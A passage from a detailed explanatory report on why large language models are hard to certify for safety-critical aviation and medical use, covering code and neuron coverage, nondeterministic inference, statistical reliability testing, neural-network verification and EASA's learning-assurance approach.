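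Because their weights are learned, the sign reader and a chatbot both lack a link between requirements and weights. How much this matters depends on the assurance level. Level D is so much lighter that a narrow learned model with good high-level requirements could plausibly meet the standard as written. A language model at level D would still need the high-level requirements.

### Full coverage from two prompts

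Structural coverage fails in the opposite way, by being too easy to achieve. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. In outline, the program that runs one looks like this:

```
while len(tokens) < limit:
    x = embedding[tokens]
    for layer in layers:
        x = x + attention(x, layer)
        x = x + feed_forward(x, layer)
    scores = output_table @ x[-1]
    token = index_of_largest(scores)
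    if token == end_of_reply:
        break
    tokens.append(token)
```

The program looks up a list of numbers for each token of the text so far and passes these lists through the layers. In each layer, the attention step mixes information between tokens, and the feed-forward step does the multiply-and-add arithmetic of an ordinary neural network. The program then appends the highest-scoring token and repeats until that token marks the end of a reply or the text reaches a length limit.

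Only two decisions in this code depend on the text: whether the text has reached the limit, and whether the new token ends the reply. The loop over the layers runs the same number of times whatever the user types. Each of the two decisions has a single condition, so even MC/DC requires only one true and one false outcome for each.

Two prompts are enough to achieve the coverage that DO-178C requires at level A. "What is the capital of France?" produces a short reply that ends by itself, and "Write out every whole number from one to a million" produces one that reaches the limit. Together, they execute every line and produce both outcomes of both decisions.

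The code inside the attention and feed-forward steps contains few branches. Some versions have a branch that turns negative values into zero, but each layer computes thousands of values, so a single token will almost certainly exercise both sides. Certain models use different blocks of weights for different tokens, usually by running the same code on another part of the weight table. Commercial serving software has many more branches, for managing memory and grouping requests. Engineers can test those in the ordinary way, and hardly any depend on what the text means.

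A second model of the same size, trained to give dangerously wrong engine procedures, would run on the same program, and the same two prompts would again give full coverage as long as it ended its short replies. The measure cannot distinguish the two models because they differ only in their weights. Cofer's talk *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that 100% coverage is too easy to reach for a neural network and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or missing requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* leaves statement coverage of the network's code out of its scope for a similar reason.

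### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) had already measured this effect on real networks. It ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, and compared the share of code lines that ran with the share of neurons that became active. A neuron is one of the values that a layer computes.

| Task | Lines of code run | Neurons activated |
| --- | --- | --- |
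| Handwritten digits | 100% | 26–33% |
| General photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 100% | 17–20% |
| Malicious Android apps | 100% | 10–29% |

*DeepXplore* proposed the right-hand column as the proper measure of testing. For a set of tests *T* and a network with neurons *N*, neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test:

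$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \ \text{for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Some evidence supported the idea. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for images of different digits. The DeepXplore tool found thousands of errors by searching for inputs that both activated idle neurons and made similar networks disagree.

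According to the paper's own figures, the full set of PDF test files activated every neuron in the PDF networks, yet those networks misclassified nearly 4% of files.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) provided the strongest early evidence against the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 sets of test images to raise neuron coverage in eight networks, and counted how often the images fooled the network. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and finding errors, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. All the errors they counted were successful adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to fool a network, so the results are weaker evidence about mistakes on ordinary inputs.

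Other researchers responded with more elaborate measures. A leading one, Neural Coverage or NLC (2023), dispenses with the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose that two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, so that the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to

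$$\frac{10^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 + 5^2}{4} = 62.5$$

so coverage has fallen because the engineer did more testing. The inventors of NLC had proposed to update the figure only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and in experiments by Kim and colleagues the order alone could lower it by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so there is no such thing as 100%.

Nearly all of this work used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these coverage measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, which are small or old by current standards. The measures showed reasonably well whether a set of tests was varied. They were nearly useless for finding errors, because inputs that the models got wrong added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests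 produced a few per cent more adversarial examples.

DO-178C uses code coverage mainly to make engineers account for any code that has not run. An idle neuron does not prompt the same inquiry, because no requirement describes when it should be active. Defenders of neuron coverage could fairly point out that code coverage is not a great predictor of bugs either, and Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that supports this. A better neuron measure might well help engineers choose tests, but it would not supply the missing requirement.

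### Functions nobody asked for

The manual assistant can also write sonnets, translate Portuguese and offer a diagnosis for a sick passenger, though no requirement calls for these functions. In a conventional program, a developer would find the lines responsible and delete them, but a language model uses the same weights for all its tasks. The broad training that lets it write sonnets also lets it handle an oddly worded question about hydraulic pressure. Even if a developer could remove everything the requirements do not mention, the model would lose the flexibility that was the reason for buying it.

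The exception in EN 50716 for untraceable parts of a design does not help, because nobody can separate a language model's unwanted abilities from its wanted ones clearly enough to show that the unwanted ones do not affect safety. Medical rules are more flexible. For example, if a nurse might ask a scheduling assistant about drug doses, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer address that misuse with protective measures instead of removing the ability.

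Narrow networks also do things that nobody intended. A runway detector, for example, might respond to a straight stretch of motorway. But it can only output coordinates, so safety engineers can work out what false coordinates would do to the landing. A company can limit a language model similarly, say by letting it choose only which page of the manual to display. Engineers can then list the possible outcomes: the pilot sees the right page, the wrong page or nothing. The model is as general as before, but the product is a search function. Of all the obstacles, this one results most clearly from generality, and overcoming it means giving up most of that generality in use.

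### What engineering and contracts can fix

Unpredictable output is one of the easier problems to solve, but setting a model's "temperature" to zero is not enough. This turns off the random choice of tokens, which should make replies repeatable, but in practice they still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explained why. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

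The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. Occasionally this changes which token scores highest, and the replies diverge from that point. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported cutting the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. An onboard aircraft computer that handled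 one request at a time might hardly have this problem.

Repeatability makes a test result trustworthy only for the exact prompt tested. The result doesn't show how the model will respond if one word changes, so open-ended input is just as hard to cover.

Changes by the supplier are also fixable, though the fix sometimes costs extra. If a device calls a model over the internet and the supplier replaces the weights without the manufacturer's consent, the manufacturer cannot keep the record of exact versions that IEC 62304 requires. The manufacturer can avoid this by running a downloaded copy or negotiating a contract that holds one version fixed.

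A frozen model can become outdated. Luettig and colleagues note that even a perfectly implemented learned component can drift from its intended behaviour when conditions in the world change. Updating the model means certifying it again. Conventional avionics avoids part of this problem by keeping changeable facts out of the program. Airlines, for example, load new navigation data every 28 days without changing the software. A language model's weights mix facts and skills, but the assistant's designers could get some of the same benefit by supplying the current manual with each question.

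The vendors of leading models disclose little about their training data, and most companies that release their models' weights still withhold the data. An avionics applicant needs development evidence even for off-the-shelf software, so if training data take the place of low-level requirements, an applicant without access to them lacks a whole layer of that evidence. Undisclosed data matter less for a medical-device manufacturer, because IEC 62304 allows components whose internal design is unknown.

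The secrecy of the training data is a commercial obstacle, because a vendor could show the data to an authority in confidence, or a consortium could train its own model on documented text. But disclosure would achieve less than it does for a runway detector. A reviewer can assess whether a set of runway images represents the airports and weather in which the detector will operate. A language model's training text comes from much of the written internet, and nobody collected it to represent pilots' questions. No reviewer could read more than a tiny fraction of it.

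### Conventional specifications are incomplete too

All this arguably holds AI to a standard that other software does not meet, as the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents showed. Authorities also accept explicitly statistical requirements. Luettig and colleagues cite the rule for satellite navigation in visual flight, which requires an accuracy of 0.124 nautical miles with 95% probability. They also describe a pass-or-fail method for approving low-visibility landing systems based on at least 46 successful approaches.

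The objection refutes the claims that only completely specified software can be safe and that regulators cannot accept probabilities. It also considerably strengthens the case for certifying narrow learned models. A runway detector's accuracy can be measured under stated conditions, much like a navigation receiver's, so an authority that accepts the receiver has less reason to reject the detector on principle.

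It does much less for a general-purpose model. When investigators find a requirement missing from a conventional specification, engineers can write it, change the few lines of code it affects and trace the consequences. The spoiler logic can also do very little outside its specification, because it can only extend the panels or leave them down. The manual assistant's specification covers only a small part of what the model can do, and a new requirement does not correspond to any particular weights that an engineer could change. The developer can train the model further on the case that went wrong, but that may change its answers to questions it used to get right, so engineers can no longer rely on the earlier test results.

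## Can testing or mathematical proof supply the missing evidence?

A maker who cannot trace a model's behaviour to requirements could try to show directly that the behaviour is safe. Testers can run the model many times and count the failures, or mathematicians can try to prove that certain failures are impossible. Neither approach requires knowing what a particular weight does. Testing works for modest reliability targets, and proof works for simple properties of small networks, but neither is close to sufficient for a large language model in a critical role.

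### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a company builds an assistant on a language model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It wants to claim that fewer than one consultation in a thousand ends in dangerous advice. Testers run *n* consultations and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of this clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can claim 95% confidence if an assistant that only just missed the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

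$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, the company needs 2,995 consultations without a failure. If it allows one failure during the test, it needs about 4,740.

The same formula gives very different results for the targets safety engineers use. The FAA's circular on system design assigns approximate probabilities per flight hour to the regulation's terms: 10⁻⁵ for "remote", 10⁻⁷ for "extremely remote" and 10⁻⁹ for "extremely improbable".

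| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| One dangerous answer in 1,000 consultations | 3,000 consultations |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Major aircraft failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| Hazardous aircraft failure, 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours, or 3,420 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

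Running a hundred simulators in parallel could cut the 34 years to about four months, but the last row would still take 3,420 years.

A target of 10⁻⁹ isn't especially strict, given that each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

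### Why avionics software has no failure-rate target

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A unit that only just met it would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

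The two NASA engineers also examined shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Later bugs are rarer and take longer to find, and for one experimental program the trend implied that it would take 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be removed. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. A language model used to check another may also fail on the same inputs, since both have probably learned from much the same text.

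Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their analysis, an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to give even odds on a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics software standard of the time, which set no numerical targets for software errors because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". It relied on evidence of good process instead, as DO-178C still does. Other industries kept some statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it at SIL 4, while recognising that extremely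 high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Guidelines for British nuclear power avoided the problem by assuming that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it is, so the plant needs other protection too.

Process evidence does not demonstrate 10⁻⁹ either, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

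$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

so eight successes out of eight justify only 90%. A language-model developer could fairly object that avionics software gets its certificate without anyone showing that it meets the target.

Conventional software has a reasonable chance of containing no dangerous faults, and early service without failure can add confidence that it has none. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. But the certification authority initially needs confidence in only the first six months of a small fleet's operation. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet. This argument depends on a good starting chance that the software has no faults, which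 nobody would claim for a large language model.

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimistic conclusion. Testing against even extreme targets becomes feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test each input quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of testing time falls from a million years to 16 months. A medicines assistant is somewhat like this, because one patient might consult it once a week, while the company can run thousands of simulated consultations an hour. Computing time is then a minor constraint. But someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which, as Butler and Finelli noted, often takes much longer than producing it.

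### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent samples of real use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody can recognise a failure. A runway detector with well-described operating conditions can come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. For a general-purpose assistant, the assumptions about sampling and recognising failures are the hardest to meet.

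The medicines assistant might give dangerous advice on one in ten questions about herbal remedies and make no other mistakes. If one in a thousand test questions is about herbal remedies, its failure rate in testing is one in 10,000, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. But if one in fifty real questions is about herbal remedies, the true failure rate is one in 500, twice the claimed limit. The test result was accurate for the test questions, but too few of them were about herbal remedies.

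For a narrow model, the operational design domain defines the conditions engineers need to sample. Nobody knows what people will ask an open-ended assistant until they use it, and their questions may change once they learn what it can do. For an assistant that answers patients' questions, a supervised trial would help because the company could sample real questions while pharmacists read every reply before the patient sees it. The result would apply only to similar patients who ask similar questions.

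The assumption that test prompts are independent is also easy to violate. If testers write 300 questions and rephrase each one ten ways, they have 3,000 prompts but perhaps only a little more evidence than 300 would give. Published test questions can leak into training data and inflate scores, which *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes as a critical flaw in current evaluations.

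The company also needs someone to judge the answers. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes on each transcript would need 500 hours to review 3,000 consultations. If the pharmacist misses half of the dangerous answers, the company needs twice as many trials. If the pharmacist wrongly marks one safe answer in 200 as dangerous, there will be about 15 false alarms, and a single one is enough to end a failure-free run. Another language model could grade millions of transcripts cheaply, but its errors would limit what the company could claim.

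Even physical systems can be hard to judge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies how to assess a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it. Salako and Muhammad also found that records of how often the monitor failed, without the type of failure, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Similarly, a single failure rate for a medicines assistant would count sending a healthy patient to a doctor the same as missing an overdose.

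Engineers in other fields reduce the number of trials by deliberately sampling the riskiest cases and correcting for this in the calculation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open challenge and proposes a method of its own. It also cites an earlier approach that uses a trained predictor of harmfulness to guide the sampling. With these techniques, testers can find rare bad outputs in fewer trials, but they still need a definition of a bad output and a realistic mix of prompts.

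### Using prior evidence to shorten the test

The basic formula leaves out everything the assessor knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the test results then update. But few assessors could justify a complete distribution, and an arbitrary choice can make the system look safer than it is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no worse than some engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the claim *p*, and then uses the least favourable of all the distributions that fit this statement.

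Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the least favourable case. After *n* trials without a failure, it has the true rate at *ε* with probability *θ*, and just above *p* otherwise. The confidence that the system meets the claim is then

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For the medicines assistant, let the claim be one failure in 1,000 and the engineering goal one in 10,000. The number of trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting point:

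| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free consultations needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Basic formula, no prior | 2,995 |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Under the basic formula, a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the cars need 476 million.

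The method needs prior confidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest a self-driving car could earn with simple, conventional safety subsystems that engineers can verify in the usual way. A language model on its own has no similar subsystems. Its developer could point to earlier versions that all met the engineering goal, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no accepted measure of how similar two software products are, and a new generation of model may differ from the last in important ways. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the testing lasts.

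Real tests may not be independent either, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to such cases. They found that unless an assessor has a certain amount of confidence before testing starts, even a long run of successes will eventually reduce confidence, because the trials may have been too much alike. They also found that each failure greatly increases the amount of further testing needed, which is a problem for a system that is expected to fail occasionally.

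Each update also requires more testing. Suppose the first version of the self-driving car has completed its 69 million miles and the company releases a second. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse than the first, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The second figure is far higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong prior applied only to the old version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found that evidence carries over similarly poorly when the car stays the same but moves from winter to summer. In the paper's example, with a target of one failure in a thousand, 1,000 failure-free trials in the old conditions replaced only about 120 in the new ones. A vendor that replaces its model every few months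 would have to keep repeating most of the testing.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones tested. DO-333, a supplement published alongside the avionics standard DO-178C in 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, which analyze the requirements, design or code mathematically.

For example, one property of the spoiler logic is that the spoilers never extend unless the wheels carry weight or the pilot pulls the lever. In symbols,

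$$((A \land B) \lor C) \Rightarrow (A \lor C)$$

A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, a case where the spoilers extend while *A* and *C* are both false. But if both are false, "(A and B) or C" is false. No counterexample exists, which proves the property for all eight combinations without running the code.

Under DO-333, a formal method must use notation with an exact mathematical meaning and must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must justify each assumption and still run some tests on the real hardware. Where proof replaces testing, structural coverage no longer makes sense, so the developer must show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing beyond what they require. A language model's developer would therefore again face the problem of the missing specification.

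Proof also works best on systems whose designers planned for it, and nobody designs the weights of a neural network. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers could formally verify conventional flight software only if its structure made that manageable. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no application was yet simple enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. Researchers have since verified an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a C compiler, CompCert, but they designed both with the proof in mind.

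### Proving a property of a neural network

It is still possible to prove things about a trained network, because it is only arithmetic. Take a tiny one with a single input *x*, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The aim is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −2 and 3. A quick method is to calculate the range of each neuron's output and combine them. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so *y* must lie between −2 and 3. This range is correct but too wide to show whether *y* can exceed 1.

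The verifier then splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are zero. If *x* is below 0, both are zero and so is *y*. If *x* is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, and *y* equals *x*. If *x* is above 1, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The output is at most 1 in every case, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical verifiers rule out most of them by calculating the range of values each neuron can take, and split the problem into separate cases only where they must.

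The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Like the rest of the ACAS X family, it gives advice by looking up scores in very large precomputed tables. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tables are difficult to store on certified avionics hardware, so engineers have tried compressing them into neural networks. The compression loses some accuracy, and the paper describes a hybrid design, the Safety Net, that saves memory while guaranteeing correct data.

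In 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University introduced a verifier called Reluplex and tried it on 45 of these networks. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft and five outputs, one per possible advisory (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One property they checked was that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Competitors in 2025 had 116 seconds for each proof.

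ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a set of numerical ranges. The tables also specified a correct answer for each situation before anyone trained a network.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The sizes below are for networks in the competition's 2026 edition, as reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They show what researchers now try to verify, but verifiers do not necessarily settle every question about these networks in the time allowed.

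| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Given ranges of inputs never produce certain advice |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to one or more pixels |

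Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify than older networks of the same size. The two vision transformers in the competition are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Some larger networks in the competition also include transformer components, but only five of their inputs vary. Qwen3-235B, the open model that gave 80 different replies about Richard Feynman, has about three million times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers.

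The size of network that can be verified will probably keep increasing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verification techniques so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* instead proposes relating types of transformer to simpler theoretical machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand. This could establish what a given design can and cannot compute, but a hospital would also want to know what answers a particular trained model will give patients.

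The properties themselves are a bigger limitation. Most of the image properties concern robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the answer. This suits photographs because a slightly darker picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but in text, adding "not" can reverse the correct answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* observes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical description of tokens and changes in meaning.

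Researchers work around this in the sentence classifier, one version of which concerns medical queries to a chatbot. They took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists, and verifiers try to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere inside it. The proof covers the small classifier but not the much larger model that produced the numbers. A patient's own wording might also fall outside the box.

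Even a correct proof concerns an idealised network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier rules tolerated small numerical discrepancies, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample, and both would count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

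### What stays hard when proofs are cheap

AI systems now write both machine-checked proofs of major theorems and verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to build vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. The shortage of skilled labour, long a good reason to doubt that formal proof would spread, is becoming a weak one.

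Size remains a problem because it can make proofs very long. Mathematicians' theorems usually follow from a manageable set of ideas, so their proofs fit in a paper or a book. A property of a trained network may be true only because billions of numbers happen to balance out, and then the shortest proof could be an enormous calculation. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying networks of the ACAS Xu type is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of cases in the worst instances. An AI prover may find patterns that let it skip most of the work, but such patterns may not exist.

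The property may also be false. Current language models sometimes give bad advice, so a perfect prover would find a counterexample to the claim that a model never does. The developer can use the counterexample to retrain the model and try again, but it isn't evidence for a certificate.

Then somebody has to write the property down. For the medicines assistant, it might begin as

$$\text{for every question } q: \quad Safe(q, M(q))$$

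where *M* is the model. The weights define *M* exactly, but nobody has a definition of *Safe*. A developer could require that no reply mention a dose above the official maximum. That is easy to formalise, and a conventional program could enforce it without any proof about the model. But "take another if it still hurts" contains no number and could lead to an overdose. The developer could train a second network to recognise safe advice and use that as the definition. The theorem would then say that the assistant always satisfies the second network, including with any dangerous advice that the second network mistakes for safe. Cheaper proofs do not help here, because a prover needs the statement before it can start.

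### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers think formal guarantees should nonetheless be the goal for powerful AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than proof that harm is impossible.

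The proposal avoids much of the size problem, because the proof can be about a model's output instead of its weights. Suppose a language model suggests new routes for several aircraft around a storm. The world model contains the aircraft's positions, speeds and climb rates, and the specification sets a minimum distance between them. The language model, or any other program, supplies a proof that the routes keep that distance, and a small trusted checker verifies it. Nobody needs to trust the program that wrote the routes or the proof, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. The method is much more practical when proofs take little effort to produce, because each new set of routes needs its own.

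Littlewood and Strigini raised the main objection in 1993, before the proposal was made. They pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the real ones may differ. Bridge builders allow for such differences by making parts stronger than the calculations require, but software often has no obvious equivalent. The physics of aircraft routes is well understood, so the gap between description and reality is fairly small there. A world model for the medicines assistant would have to include the patient's body, what the patient understood and what they then did.

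Supporters can reply that a world model can be made deliberately cautious by covering a range of possible patients, and that experts can inspect it, unlike a table of weights. This reply is reasonable for problems whose consequences are well understood. For open-ended advice, though, a world model cautious enough to cover every plausible patient might rule out almost every answer except a referral to a pharmacist.

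Where the approach works, the safety argument for the aircraft routes depends on the checker, the world model and the specification, so these are the parts that need a certificate. The checker compares distances, and engineers can develop a program like that under DO-178C. The language model could stay uncertified, as long as its routes cannot reach an aircraft without passing the check.

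## What have aviation regulators proposed for learned software?

Of the two largest aviation regulators, EASA has published much more than the FAA about how it might certify software that learns from data. Its central idea is to replace tracing behaviour to requirements with learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Werner and colleagues summarise EASA's definition of learning assurance as everything a developer must do to be confident that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as required.

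EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. According to the blogger mefby, who summarised its latest guidance, the agency wants developers to set limits on the uncertainty and manage what remains. This approach is workable for a runway detector but harder to apply to a language model, where the first difficulty is setting the limits.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design and code, and the right side runs back up through tests, each of which checks the step opposite. EASA puts two Vs side by side to make a W. In the first V, the developer trains a model on data, and in the second, converts it into a form that can run on an aircraft.

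Suppose a company wants its runway detector to draw the runway's outline on a cockpit display during daylight approaches. The company first defines the intended function, including who will use the display and what they should not use it for. Engineers then divide the work so that the network finds the runway's corners in the camera image and conventional code does everything else, such as drawing the outline. EASA calls the learned part, together with the data processing around it, a "constituent", which other engineers can treat as one component among many.

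Next the company describes the conditions in which the network must work (its operational design domain) and derives data requirements from them: how many images it needs, from which airports, and how accurately someone must mark the corners. It divides the images into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to choose between versions, and leave the test set untouched until the end. EASA told Halldale, for its aviation-training article *Navigating the Runway*, that it wants the sets to be independent of one another. If pictures of the same airport appear in both the training and test sets, the network may score well because it has memorised the airport.

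After training, engineers climb the first V by checking generalisation, meaning how well the network does on images it has never seen. If it fails on a share *r̂* of *n* independent test images, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate *r* in the same conditions satisfies

$$r \le \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 20,000 test images and an observed failure rate of 1%, the true rate is at most about 1.9%. But the company probably took those images from video, in which successive frames are nearly identical. If the 20,000 frames come from 100 landings, and each landing provides only about one independent image, the margin above the observed rate grows from 0.9 to 12 percentage points.

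Engineers also check robustness. Darkening an image slightly should not move the corners much, and a network retrained on slightly different data should perform about as well. EASA sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on practical methods for measuring these properties.

The second V starts with implementation. The company trained its network on large computers, and the aircraft's processor may need a smaller version. A common way to shrink the network is to store each weight as one of 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.008 apart, so nearly every weight changes slightly. The company therefore repeats its tests on the aircraft's hardware, then checks the system against the original requirements. DO-178C still applies to the code that multiplies the weights.

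### How a domain stands in for traceability

EASA uses two similar terms for operating conditions. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes them in more detail for the learned part. (Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion.) For the runway detector, the operational domain might be "daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility". The ODD has to express this in quantities that affect a camera:

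| Parameter | Limit | How the aircraft can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 5 km | Satellite position and runway database |
| Sideways offset | Up to 200 m | Satellite position and runway database |
| Height of the sun | At least 5° above the horizon | Clock and position |
| Angle between camera and sun | At least 20° | Clock, position and heading |
| Visibility | At least 5 km | Airport weather report |
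| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete, wet or dry, no snow | Airport runway report |

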